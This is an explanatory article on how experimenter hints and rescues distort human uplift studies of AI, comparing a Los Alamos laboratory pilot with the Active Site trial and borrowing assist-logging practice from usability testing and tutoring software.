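# Handling experimenter rescues and hints in human uplift evaluations of AI

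## Uplift studies and why staff help participants

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give two groups the same task and tools, give only one group an AI model, and compare how far each group gets. Recent studies mostly concern large language models, with tasks ranging from legal work and programming to laboratory biology. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of running such studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Fifteen of the studies were randomised controlled trials that compared AI access with a control group. Six dealt with biology or biological risk, and seven tried in some way to gauge worst-case misuse by an attacker. The 16 studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

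The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects some of the conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK AI Security Institute uses the word for studies of how bad actors might use AI to cause real-world harm. OpenAI rarely uses it, and has applied it to the change in performance from one model version to the next. Paskov and colleagues call the word a misnomer because it suggests a gain, and some studies find none. It is safest to read uplift as the difference between people's performance with AI access and their performance using tools without AI, which can be zero or negative.

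### Why developers and governments use the results

Developers and governments want to know whether a model would help someone without training to do serious harm, for instance with a pathogen or in a cyberattack. Tests of the model alone answer only part of that question, because a model's own score is a poor guide to what a person will manage with it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The gap between what models and their users could do was wider in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial by the research organisation Active Site, found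 no significant difference between novices with and without AI in completing the main sequence of tasks.

Evaluations have legal and commercial consequences. Paskov and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations, and that the leading developers have voluntarily tied their safety frameworks to risk thresholds that evaluations test. When a threshold concerns helping people do something they otherwise could not, uplift studies test it more directly than other evaluations do. A study that understates uplift can give false confidence in a model, and one that overstates it can lead to unnecessary restrictions.

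Uplift results are also specific to the models, people and tasks tested, and they date quickly. RAND ran a cyberattack trial with 157 participants for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly statistically insignificant uplift. The same team tested AI agents a few months later and concluded, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities far more widely available than 2025 models did, even to people without special expertise.

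### The two arms and the comparison between them

Researchers randomly assign participants to groups called arms. Participants in the AI arm usually have one or more models plus the ordinary internet. Those in the control arm usually have only the internet, because a would-be attacker without AI would still have a search engine. Paskov and colleagues also heard of control groups with access to human experts or alternative software. Each choice of control group changes the baseline against which researchers measure uplift.

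Keeping the control arm from using AI requires technical restrictions. In Active Site's study, participants worked on supplied laptops, and the control arm's network and devices blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask outsiders for help. Restrictions like these leave the study's staff as almost the only people who could help a participant.

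Randomisation assigns each participant to an arm by chance. Clever, patient or experienced participants are then split roughly equally between the arms, and the balance tends to improve as the number of participants grows. If the arms differ in AI access and in nothing else that matters, a difference in results is evidence of the effect of that access. But randomisation doesn't balance the help that staff give during the study, because it balances only the characteristics participants have at the start.

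The outcome is the result that researchers choose to compare, and in uplift studies it is often simply whether a participant finished. Suppose 200 novices attempt a task, 100 in each arm, and 30 finish in the AI arm against 20 in the control arm. There are two common ways to express the gap:

- The risk difference subtracts one rate from the other: 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points.
- The risk ratio divides them: 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5.

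"Risk" is a term from medicine that means the probability of an outcome, whether good or bad. Published uplift studies use both risk differences and risk ratios. Aguirre and colleagues report differences, with an uplift of 18 percentage points for novices on their easiest challenge and 5 points for participants with a technical background, while Zhang's 4.16 is a ratio. The two measures can give very different impressions when success is rare. If 2 people in 100 finish with AI and 1 in 100 without it, the ratio is 2 but the difference is one percentage point, and one well-timed hint could account for the whole effect.

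### Why participants get stuck

Staff help participants partly because many of these tasks run in stages, and a participant who fails one stage may not have what they need to start the next. If six in ten people pass each stage of a five-stage task, about 13 in 100 reach the fifth stage and about 8 finish. The tasks are also long. Zhang allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved problems, and the Active Site trial ran to 39 sessions of four hours each.

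Early mistakes can also stay hidden. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the Active Site transcripts and notebooks to see where the AI arm went wrong on one task. The task began with a planning step at the computer, in which participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method. Of the 77 people in the arm, 60 got as far as requesting materials. By their last attempt, only 33 of those were using the right materials, and only 29 also had the right method. The other 31 were doing practical work on a plan that could not succeed, and the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Some of the 31 would no doubt have failed at the practical work anyway, but 12 of the 29 with a sound plan succeeded (41%), a much higher rate than the trial's headline figures would suggest. An expert watching a participant could have pointed out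 the wrong choice in a sentence, which is why a small act of help can matter so much in this kind of task.

Other obstacles come from the tools. Half of the AI users in the RAND cyber trial met refusals from the model, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. During preparations for a pilot study at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, volunteers repeatedly got instructions from a version of ChatGPT with voice and video to press a red button on instruments that had no such button. Some tasks are also too hard for participants. Aguirre and colleagues found that almost nobody completed their more difficult challenges, with or without AI.

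### Why staff step in

Novices in a laboratory may not recognise a hazard, and staff should put preventing injury ahead of any research question. In the report of the Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that staff should observe participants at all times, for safety as well as for data. An observer who is present for safety will also see other mistakes, and has to decide each time whether to speak.

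Fixing broken equipment has a different justification. A participant whose instrument fails is stuck for a reason unrelated to AI or the internet, so leaving the fault alone would add noise to the comparison. Unclear instructions cause a similar problem, because if a participant misreads the task, the outcome partly reflects how clearly the researchers wrote it. Both cases can be hard to identify. A novice may report a fault that is really an error of technique, and staff have to diagnose the problem before they know which it is.

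Fairness to volunteers is another reason to help. People give up days or weeks for these studies, and someone who fails the first stage of an eight-week trial can expect to spend a long time repeating it. Staff who see that person every day will want to help, and if the study has no rule about helping, they have only their instincts to guide them.

Staff also help because they want data on the later stages of a task. A study in which nearly everyone fails at stage two provides almost no data on stages three to five, where AI may matter most. At Los Alamos, an expert offered help to volunteers who were stuck, partly so that each would complete as much of the work as possible. Romero-Severson and colleagues went on to recommend dividing tasks into independent segments, which participants can attempt even after failing the previous one. Reaching the next stage then no longer depends on staff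 deciding to help during the session.

### Kinds of contact

Staff help is any act by study personnel that could change a participant's progress. Such acts include replacing a faulty cable and explaining how to start again, which are different enough to be worth separating.

| Kind of contact | What staff do | How it can affect the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Safety intervention | Stop or correct an unsafe act | The correction may also reveal an error in the participant's method |
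| Technical repair | Fix or replace faulty equipment, software or supplies | It restores the intended conditions, but may tell the participant that the method was sound |
| Clarification of the task | Explain what the instructions require | It can drift into explaining how to meet them |
| Hint | Give information or direction and leave the participant to do the step | It supplies knowledge that the assigned tools had not supplied |
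| Help with prompting | Help the participant put a question to the AI model | Only the AI arm can receive it |
| Guided restart | Advise on how to proceed and let the participant begin again | It adds both advice and another attempt |
| Move to the next stage | Let the participant start a later stage without passing the earlier one | Results at the later stage no longer depend on success at the earlier one |

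A rescue is help that staff give because a participant cannot continue, such as a guided restart or a move to the next stage. A hint is not always a rescue, because staff may give one to a participant who is just slow.

Clarifications and hints are harder to tell apart during a session than in a written protocol. Suppose a participant in a programming task asks whether the output on the screen is good enough. Telling them that the program has to run on all the test files is a clarification. Telling them to look again at the third file is a hint, and it may save them an hour. Help with prompting is even harder to classify. The Los Alamos experts helped people write a further prompt without explicitly leading them to the next step, but knowing what to ask is a large part of what a novice lacks. A control participant with a poorly worded web search has the same need. Unless staff help with searches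 too, the AI arm gets a benefit that comes from neither the model nor the participant.

### A success with help

Clinical trials have terms for this problem. Rescue therapy is extra treatment that doctors give a patient when the assigned treatment is not controlling the condition. An intercurrent event is an event after treatment starts, such as rescue or withdrawal, that affects the outcome or how to interpret it. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all randomised participants in their assigned arm, whatever happened later. A per-protocol analysis is meant to estimate the effect when people follow the protocol, often by excluding those who departed from it. Before choosing an analysis, statisticians try to settle the estimand, a precise statement of the effect they want to estimate, including how to account for intercurrent events.

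In the earlier example of 200 novices, 30 finished in the AI arm and 20 in the control arm. If staff had rescued 4 of the 30 and 8 of the 20, the same data would give two arithmetically correct results, depending on how rescued finishes are counted. If every finish counts as a success, the risk difference is still 10 percentage points and the risk ratio 1.5. If a rescued finish counts as a failure, the AI arm has 26 successes and the control arm 12, so the difference grows to 14 points and the ratio to about 2.2.

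If a participant finishes the task after being rescued, scoring that as a success credits the AI model or the search engine with work that a member of staff did. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that volunteers without AI mostly managed the task, but warn against treating this as a "ground truth" because experts had helped those who were stuck. Scoring a rescued participant as a failure assumes that they would never have got past the obstacle alone. Another afternoon of searching or one better prompt might have been enough, but nobody can check because the rescue ended the unaided attempt.

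## Two laboratory trials: one that helped stuck participants and one that did not

Few researchers have tested AI uplift with novices in a working biology laboratory, and the teams behind the two most detailed public accounts treated stuck participants in opposite ways. At Los Alamos, experts offered help to anyone who could not go on. In the Active Site trial, staff gave no technical instruction for eight weeks and used fixed rules to decide when a participant could start the next task. Most of the Los Alamos volunteers reached the end of their task, but nobody can tell how many would have done so without help. The Active Site trial gives a much clearer picture of what novices did on their own, but only nine completed the tasks that mattered most.

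### How the Los Alamos experts helped

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of the national laboratory who had no hands-on experience in laboratory biology, and randomly assigned five to each arm. The AI arm had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers encouraged participants in this arm to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which searches the web and writes a long report on what it finds. The control arm had the internet without AI. All ten participants had the same instructions, supplies and equipment, and they worked separately while observers watched.

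The task was a common exercise in which bacteria take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it. It took about three days, and each day's work depended on the result of the day before. Overnight growth of the bacteria was the main sign that a participant had succeeded that day. At the end, the researchers tested the samples for the protein. A technician had already checked that the task could be completed with the materials provided.

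During an attempt, an expert offered help to any participant who said they were stuck or didn't know how to proceed. The paper's only example is help with writing a further prompt. When a participant could not continue at all, an expert gave brief guidance on how to proceed with the second of the two attempts allowed. This guidance is a rescue, while help with a prompt is closer to a hint. The paper gives no limit on how long the guidance could last or how often participants could ask for help, so the experts must have decided much of this themselves. An expert who helped someone write a ChatGPT prompt would also have known which arm that person was in.

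### Recounting the Los Alamos results

Romero-Severson and colleagues published every participant's result for every day, so anyone can recount the outcomes.

| Outcome | Control arm | AI arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 40 points |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 20 points |
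| Protein confirmed, first attempt only | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 20 points |
| Protein confirmed, within two attempts | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 20 points |

If success means completing the three days, allowing a second attempt halves the gap between the arms and lowers the risk ratio from 3 to about 1.3. If success means that the laboratory test detected the protein, the gap is 20 points with or without the second attempt. The two measures differ because one person in each arm passed all three days but made no detectable protein.

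Four controls and two AI users failed their first attempt. Two of the four controls and one of the two AI users then succeeded on their second. Second attempts therefore worked equally often in both arms, and the gap narrowed only because twice as many controls needed one. The same would happen in a much larger study if controls failed more often and second attempts worked equally well in both arms.

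The trial had far too few participants to show whether AI helped. With five people in each arm, one person changes an arm's completion rate by 20 percentage points. Four of the ten finished at the first attempt. If AI access had made no difference, random assignment would have put at least three of those four in the AI arm about 26% of the time. Seven finished within two attempts, and a split at least as favourable to AI as the one observed would occur by chance half the time. The authors acknowledge that the study was too small for statistically significant results, but they consider the results consistent with uplift.

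The paper's text reports that one more control participant succeeded on the second attempt, but its table reports two. The table is almost certainly right, because the text later gives a total of three successful controls out of five, which is only possible if two succeeded on the second attempt.

Second attempts also differed between participants. According to the paper, a participant who failed could repeat the whole three-day process, but two controls who had passed day 1 and failed day 2 began their second attempt on day 2. A third control and two AI users with the same record went back to day 1. The paper does not explain the difference. Perhaps the two controls still had usable material from day 1. Starting on day 2 was probably a small advantage, since all four people who repeated day 1 passed it. But one of the two controls who started there finished the process, and counting that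 result as a failure would return the gap within two attempts to 40 points.

### Help that nobody counted

Experts offered help during first attempts as well as second attempts, so the first-attempt results cannot be treated as unaided and the second-attempt results as aided. Romero-Severson and colleagues do not report how many times the experts helped, when they did so or which arm the recipients were in.

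If the experts followed their own rule, the table implies that four controls and two AI users received guidance before a second attempt. The help given during an attempt cannot be determined. The three AI users and one control who finished on their first attempt may each have had no hints or several. If two of those three AI users got past day 2 only because an expert improved their prompts, and the control had no help, the unaided gap at the first attempt would have been zero. If only the control needed the expert, the gap would have been 60 points.

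This affects the main purpose of a pilot, which is to find out whether the task suits a larger trial. The authors want a task with high "resolution", meaning that very few people can complete it without AI. A task that most controls can finish leaves little room for AI to make a difference. They judged that their own task had low resolution, but conceded that the experts' help made the controls' results an unreliable guide. Only one control in five finished at the first attempt even with help on offer, so the task may have been harder than they concluded. Someone planning a larger trial from these results would have to guess the unaided success rate, and could recruit too few people if they guessed too high.

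Romero-Severson and colleagues have a possible defence, because they don't think uplift studies should aim at formal hypothesis tests. They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather have a detailed description of where novices go wrong and how AI changes the way they work. An expert who gets a stuck volunteer moving again does produce more behaviour to describe, but a description of how novices cope with obstacles is seriously incomplete if it leaves out the times an expert helped them.

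### Independent segments and rules for observers

The Los Alamos team recommends dividing the task into independent segments, which would remove much of the need for improvised help. For a task like theirs, researchers would have to give every participant suitable starting material each day, regardless of what that participant had produced the day before.

The pilot's results show why that would be useful. Only four people reached day 3 on the first attempt, and seven did when second attempts are counted. All of them passed. Day 3 may have been easy for anyone, or only for people capable enough to get through day 2, where most of the failures happened. If all ten had attempted day 3, the researchers could have begun to tell these explanations apart, and they would have compared the two full arms rather than only the participants left in each.

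Segments also ease a conflict in the paper's other advice. The paper recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, and it suggests creating obstacles on purpose, for example by limiting time or supplying incomplete materials. These obstacles would leave more people stuck and put more pressure on staff to step in. Staff have less reason to step in if participants move on to the next segment anyway.

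Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend giving observers a clear standard for dealing with participants, covering when to intervene for safety and how to avoid contaminating the results. They do not draft the standard, which is the difficult part. Ideally, several observers would take notes independently, so that one person's blind spots matter less. They also want researchers to record the number and type of mistakes in each segment and to rely on physical measurements rather than an observer's impression of how well things went.

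### The no-help rule at Active Site

Hong and colleagues wanted to simulate a novice with nobody to ask for help. Their 153 participants, 77 in the AI arm and 76 in the control arm, worked "without direct technical instruction from study staff". Staff told them the goal of each task but not the procedure. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and nobody taught them to use the equipment. The researchers also barred contact with outsiders and prohibited studying the tasks between sessions.

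Participants could attempt each task as many times as they liked. At Los Alamos, a second attempt came with an expert's guidance, so the effect of retrying can't be separated from the effect of the advice. At Active Site, a participant who failed could try again with no more help than before. Repeated attempts are also realistic, since a determined person working alone is unlikely to stop after one failure.

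Active Site also handled prompting differently. Before randomisation, every participant took a four-hour course on using language models, including those later assigned to work without one. The course covered prompting and the models' tendency to make things up, with examples unrelated to the study. The AI arm then received no further help with prompting. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that trials like this measure the model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Four hours may not have been enough, since 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for the models to look at. The Los Alamos experts made up for that kind of inexperience as the work went on, so it is hard to tell whose prompting skill the pilot measured.

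Hong and colleagues also kept most staff from knowing which arm each participant was in. An independent statistician randomised the participants and entered the assignments into a database that hid them from staff. Participants went by pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf" and used a secret code to submit samples. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples and mixed the two arms together before anyone assessed them. Staff who don't know a participant's arm can't favour one arm when they assess samples or decide whether to give a hint.

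The blinding was probably less complete in the laboratory. Active Site writes in its summary of the trial that trained safety officers oversaw the participants continuously. Hong and colleagues count only the two coordinators as unblinded, but the arms worked in separate spaces and one was full of people consulting chatbots, so anyone who spent time there could have guessed which arm it was. A rule against technical instruction still allows staff to correct a dangerous act or fix a machine, and Hong and colleagues do not report how often either happened. It is fair to say that participants worked without technical instruction, but staff may still have influenced them.

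### What the novices achieved without instruction

The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%) succeeded at all three. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

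The researchers had planned for much higher rates, 18.8% in the control arm and 40.4% in the AI arm. Subject specialists and experienced forecasters, in a survey, had estimated 12% and 27%, which were still far too high. Active Site notes that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

Results for the separate tasks give a fuller picture:

| Task | What a participant needed before starting | AI arm succeeded | Control arm succeeded |
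|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | Nothing | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | The warm-up's looser standard, or ten days of attempts | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | The same | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | Success at growing cells | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | The same as for growing cells, but not before session 23 | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample, though the difference in growing cells was close (P = 0.059). The AI arm succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average.

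Hong and colleagues then broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it, and counted how many people in each arm reached each step. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17.) In a statistical model of how far people got, the probability that AI access helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

That is weaker evidence of a benefit than it sounds, because the 22 steps are not separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few people who get further than the rest can put their arm ahead at several steps. The result also depends on where the researchers put the steps. For virus production, the AI arm led at every step, but the arms were level at 13% on the intermediate milestone that the researchers had registered in advance, which was harder to meet than the nearest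 step. The step counts make a modest benefit plausible, particularly early in a task, but they don't show whether it would have led to more completed work with more time.

### Rules that did the work of rescue

Even without rescues, participants needed a way to move from one task to the next. At first, they could start growing cells and assembling DNA only after passing a warm-up, which required measuring a series of samples to within 5%, with equally small variation between repeats. So few people managed this at the start that on day 2 the researchers added a looser milestone of 10%, which was enough to move on. Participants who had not reached that milestone by day 10 could move on anyway, and could keep trying the warm-up until the study ended.

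Letting someone past a stage they have failed is what a rescue does, but here nobody had to decide whether a particular person deserved it. The conditions for moving on were the same in both arms, they applied whether or not staff had noticed the person struggling, and they came with no advice. Readers of the paper can also see what those conditions were, even without a record of each case.

The change probably produced much more data. About 18% of the AI arm and 22% of the control arm never met the strict 5% standard. If the original gate had remained, they would have spent up to eight weeks on the warm-up and scored zero on everything else. Those zeros would mostly have reflected how well people handled one instrument rather than how well they could do the rest of the work.

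A rule applied equally to both arms can still help one more than the other. The AI arm met the strict standard sooner, after a median of about two days compared with three for the control arm, and in fewer attempts (five compared with eight). Slower participants gain most from a looser standard, and the control arm had somewhat more of them. Waiting for day 10 also used up a quarter of the sessions.

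The later gate, between growing cells and producing a virus, had no stated time limit. Participants who never succeeded with their cells could not attempt virus production. This doesn't affect the main measure, since they had already failed one of its three tasks, but it does affect the comparison for virus production. The AI arm's lead of 18% to 12% comes partly from having more people pass the gate, 53 against 42. Among those who passed, the lead was smaller, with 14 AI users (26%) and 9 controls (21%) producing the virus. Even this comparison may be biased, because the people who passed are no longer a random selection from each arm. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of AI on individual tasks from the effects of these prerequisites, timing and participants' choices about what to work on.

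Staff gave everyone the DNA they needed for the virus task, so failing to assemble DNA did not stop anyone from attempting it. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend this kind of segment. Fourteen AI users and nine controls produced the virus, but only four of those AI users and five of those controls had completed all three core tasks. Participants had to succeed with their cells before attempting the virus task, so the other ten AI users and four controls must have failed to assemble their DNA. If participants had needed their own DNA to continue, 14 of the 23 successes at virus production would not have happened.

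The drawback, Hong and colleagues caution, is that participants never joined the steps into one continuous workflow, so the results can't show whether they could have completed a real one. Researchers also can't calculate the overall success rate from the rates for the separate steps. If skill at assembling DNA were unrelated to skill at producing the virus, about 3% of the AI arm and 2% of the control arm would have managed both. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Researchers who use segments therefore still have to count the people who pass all of them.

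### Thresholds that changed along the way

The researchers changed two other pass marks. They lowered the minimum yield for the DNA task from 5 micrograms to 1 before anyone had submitted a sample, because the kits they supplied could not reliably produce more. They cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the study ended, but before the analysts knew who was in which arm. Participants had received only small amounts of DNA, and the new figure matched what the study's staff could achieve.

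Both changes corrected a standard that the supplies had made unreasonably hard to meet. They applied to both arms, and blinding prevented anyone from adjusting them to favour one. But the virus threshold is part of the main measure, and the researchers lowered it after all the samples were in. The reported successes use the lower threshold. There were nine completions in total, so it would be useful to know how many would have met the original threshold.

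Hong and colleagues also replaced their registered statistical test with one better suited to rare outcomes, again before unblinding. They disclosed the timing of and reason for each change, so readers can judge whether the changes matter. Readers of the Los Alamos paper cannot judge the experts' decisions in this way.

### What each team gained and gave up

The Los Alamos team got seven of its ten volunteers to the last day of a three-day task, which was very useful for a pilot meant to find out how such a study works in practice. But because of the help volunteers received, none of the success rates describes what novices can do on their own, with or without AI. Better records would have made this much less of a problem. Even a list of who received help on which day would have let readers separate unaided finishes from the rest.

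Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and, according to the METR post, took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. The researchers calculated afterward that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. They suggest that future teams run larger pilots to estimate success rates, or give participants more time.

In return, the trial left a record that other researchers could re-examine. Rodriguez and colleagues did so for the DNA task and found that the original step counts had overstated the AI arm's progress. Hong and colleagues had credited 56 of its members with requesting the correct materials. Many of those 56 had requested several sets, only some of them correct, and their notebooks showed that a good number then used the wrong ones. Excluding people who used the wrong materials or unsuitable methods left the 29 with a sound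 plan.

That reanalysis depended on staff having left the mistakes uncorrected. If an expert had checked each participant's plan and pointed out the wrong choices, more people would have started the practical work with a chance of succeeding, and there would be better data on whether novices have the manual skill for it. But the notebooks would then have recorded the expert's choices, and it would have been much harder to discover that the models' bad advice was one of the main obstacles. That finding is arguably more important than the data on manual skill for judging how dangerous the next generation of models might be, because a better model can fix the advice without the novice becoming any more skilled.

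For estimating what novices can do on their own, the Active Site approach is clearly better, and its gates show that a study can withhold help without leaving participants stuck at the first obstacle for eight weeks. Its weakness was that one gate never opened, which kept nearly four in ten participants out of the virus task. The Los Alamos approach suits early work on a new task, when researchers mainly want to learn where people get stuck, as long as nobody later treats its success rates as a baseline.

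### Laboratory trials since

The METR post called for trials of this kind to be run about twice a year, and Active Site has said it intends to repeat its own. A published successor with a stated rule on staff help is hard to find. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites the 153-person trial for randomised evidence on laboratory work, and Rodriguez and colleagues were still analysing the trial's 2025 data in November 2026. Developers may have run smaller laboratory studies and either described them in the documents that accompany new models or not published them. The public evidence on how staff help affects laboratory uplift comes mainly from a pilot in which staff help wasn't counted and a trial in which staff tried not to give any.

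## Defining and logging each act of help

Readers of the paper can't tell how many times the Los Alamos experts helped someone. Other fields routinely help people who get stuck and have settled ways of recording that help, and what each field records determines which questions anyone can answer later. Usability testers count the times a moderator helps someone use a product, tutoring programs log every hint, and doctors in drug trials write down each dose of rescue medication.

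### Assists in usability tests

In a usability test, people attempt set tasks with a product while a moderator watches. The moderator wants to know whether people can use the product unaided but, like the staff of an uplift study, is tempted to help when someone gets stuck on the second task of five. Moderators often do help. The Common Industry Format, a standard layout for reporting such tests, defines an assist as direct procedural help that the moderator gives a participant who cannot proceed, so that the participant can carry on.

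This format requires testers who give assists to calculate two completion rates. The unassisted rate counts only the people who finished a task without an assist, and the assisted rate adds those who finished after one. Testers must also report how many assists they gave and of what type. Looking something up in the product's manual or help pages isn't an assist, because those come with the product. The AI model and the search engine in an uplift study should be treated the same way, so a participant's questions to the model aren't assists, no matter how many they ask.

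ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2006) made the format an international standard. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) replaced that standard and covers every type of usability evaluation, whereas the 2006 edition covered only test reports. The definition of an assist given here comes from the older format, on which the US government still bases its guidance for voting machines.

A sample report by Bevan (1999), in *Common Industry Format for Usability Test Reports*, describes the simplest case, in which participants get no help. Eight office workers installed a computer diary, added a contact and scheduled a meeting. Each worked alone in a room while the testers watched through a one-way mirror, and telephoned after finishing each task. All eight completed the first two tasks and seven completed the third. The testers had told them that nobody would help, so the column headed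 "Unassisted Task Completion Rate" is enough to report these results. The testers also counted how often each person consulted the manual. The one person who failed to schedule the meeting had consulted it three times during that task, more than anyone else.

Most moderators sit closer than that and do help. NIST's *CIF for Voting Systems*, written by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for makers of voting machines, sorts their assists into three types:

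- Technical assistance gets someone going again after a fault in the system.
- Instructional assistance clarifies the test's own instructions.
- Task assistance helps someone complete the task itself, usually because they need it done before they can start the next one.

If a participant completes a task with task assistance, the tester records the help and scores the task as a failure. NIST's reason is that assists "can artificially inflate users' success rates". The failure applies only to that task, so the participant can still pass the next one.

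Under this rule, all three second-attempt completions at Los Alamos would count as failures, because the experts' guidance before those attempts was task assistance.

The same institute's earlier template for testing electronic health records (NIST, 2010) handles assisted completions less well. It counts a task as a success if the participant reaches the correct outcome without assistance in the time allowed, and as a failure if the participant gives up, does the task wrongly or runs out of time. A correct result reached in time but with help fits neither definition, and the template's results table has no column for assists. The template forbids moderators to explain how to use the software, so it may have been written on the assumption that the case would never arise.

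### Why both completion rates matter

*A Multipurpose Platform for Ambient Assisted Living (ActiveAdvice)* shows how far apart the two rates can be. It reports a test of a website about products that help older people live at home. The researchers gave 32 people three tasks and recorded whether each person succeeded alone, succeeded after prompts or did not succeed.

| Task | Succeeded alone | Succeeded alone or after prompts |
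|---|---|---|
| Find an alarm watch | 14 (44%) | 24 (75%) |
| Use the product finder to find a device that locates a person | 12 (38%) | 26 (81%) |
| Find a product to suit a neighbour's need | 15 (47%) | 22 (69%) |

Counting prompted successes reverses the order of the tasks. The neighbour's product, the easiest to find alone, becomes the hardest, while the product finder goes from hardest to easiest. Perhaps the product finder had one obstacle that a prompt could clear, since participants complained that its filtering questions were confusing. A reader who saw only one column would draw the wrong conclusion about where people need help.

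Researchers lose this information when they merge categories. *Design, Development, and Evaluation of an mHealth App*, a test of an app for reporting the side effects of cancer treatment, puts "not solved or solved with help" in a single column. For the task of finding more information about a side effect, three of the ten participants are in that column. The completion rate without help is therefore 70%, but the rate including help could be anything from 70% to 100%.

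Merging assisted completions with failures does no harm when only the unassisted rate matters, as with many medical devices. In its 2016 guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says participants in validation tests, the final check that people can use a device safely, should work as independently and naturally as possible, without interference from the moderator. It considers asking participants to think aloud useful in earlier tests but unacceptable in validation. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction*, a test of intensive care equipment, similarly counted a task as not completed if the participant needed the moderator's help, but as completed if the participant made an error and corrected it alone. The target success rate was at least 70%.

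The FDA allows testers to provide a telephone help line if real users could call one, as long as the person answering is outside the room and does not guide the caller through the test's tasks. Help that would be available in real life is part of the conditions being tested. By the same reasoning, a novice working alone could call an equipment supplier about a broken machine, but could not ask an expert watching the test what to do next.

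### Grading the help

A simple count of assists gives the same weight to a single word and a ten-minute explanation. Dumas and Loring warn in *Moderating Usability Tests* (2008) that counting assists is complicated because they are not all the same. Evaluators can address this by defining levels of help before the test begins.

*Development and Evaluation of a Transportation Planning e-Tool for Older Adults* defines three levels of help. At level 1, an assistant identified the problem and clarified the task. At level 2, the assistant gave a clue about what information the participant needed and where to find it. At level 3, the assistant gave part of the solution by pointing out where the information was on the website. Four assistants followed these rules, and the researchers recorded one of five outcomes for every subtask: completed alone, completed with level 1, 2, or 3 help, or not completed.

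With this record, readers who consider clarification harmless can add the level 1 completions to the unaided ones, and stricter readers can leave them out. Recording help by subtask also shows where people got stuck. *A Mobile Phone App for the Self-Management of Pediatric Concussion* uses counts of assists for this purpose, and its fourth task stood out as a severe problem. But one of the 14 participants failed the third task without receiving any assists, so counting assists can't replace recording failures.

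Coding rules also have to state what does not count as help. In *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of how teenagers find privacy and safety settings on social media, an attempt still counted as independent if researchers repeated the wording of the task, supplied a login code or fixed a technical fault. If they gave any hint about where to go or what to select, it counted as an assisted completion, even if the teenager performed the last step alone.

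Without such rules, different kinds of contact end up under one label. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) tested a system that guides people through assembly work. The researchers recorded clarifications, corrections and times when an experimenter advanced the system by hand all as "interruptions". In an uplift study, that category would include both harmless explanations and full rescues. The eight participants did between 6 and 12 trials each, and the researchers also could not determine why sessions ended because the reasons had not been recorded.

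### Hint logs in tutoring software

Tutoring programs avoid much of this trouble because the software gives the help and can log it automatically. Andes, a physics tutor, coaches every student through each problem until it is solved, if necessary by giving a "bottom-out" hint that tells the student exactly what to enter. Since everyone finishes, completion rates don't show who needed help.

*Productive Dialog During Collaborative Problem Solving* (2008) therefore compares students by their use of bottom-out hints. The researchers divided each student's hints on a problem by the number of entries made, so that students who typed more would not appear to need more help. Students who explained their work alone averaged 0.16 hints per entry, while those who explained it jointly averaged 0.05. The difference was nearly one standard deviation and statistically significant. However, students working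 together could also help each other, and Andes counted only its own hints.

A laboratory study that rescued everyone would have the same problem with its completion rates and could use the same kind of measure. The measure is harder to interpret with human helpers, because Andes follows the same program for every student, while one expert may explain readily and another may wait to be asked. A difference in hints between the arms would then partly reflect which expert was helping.

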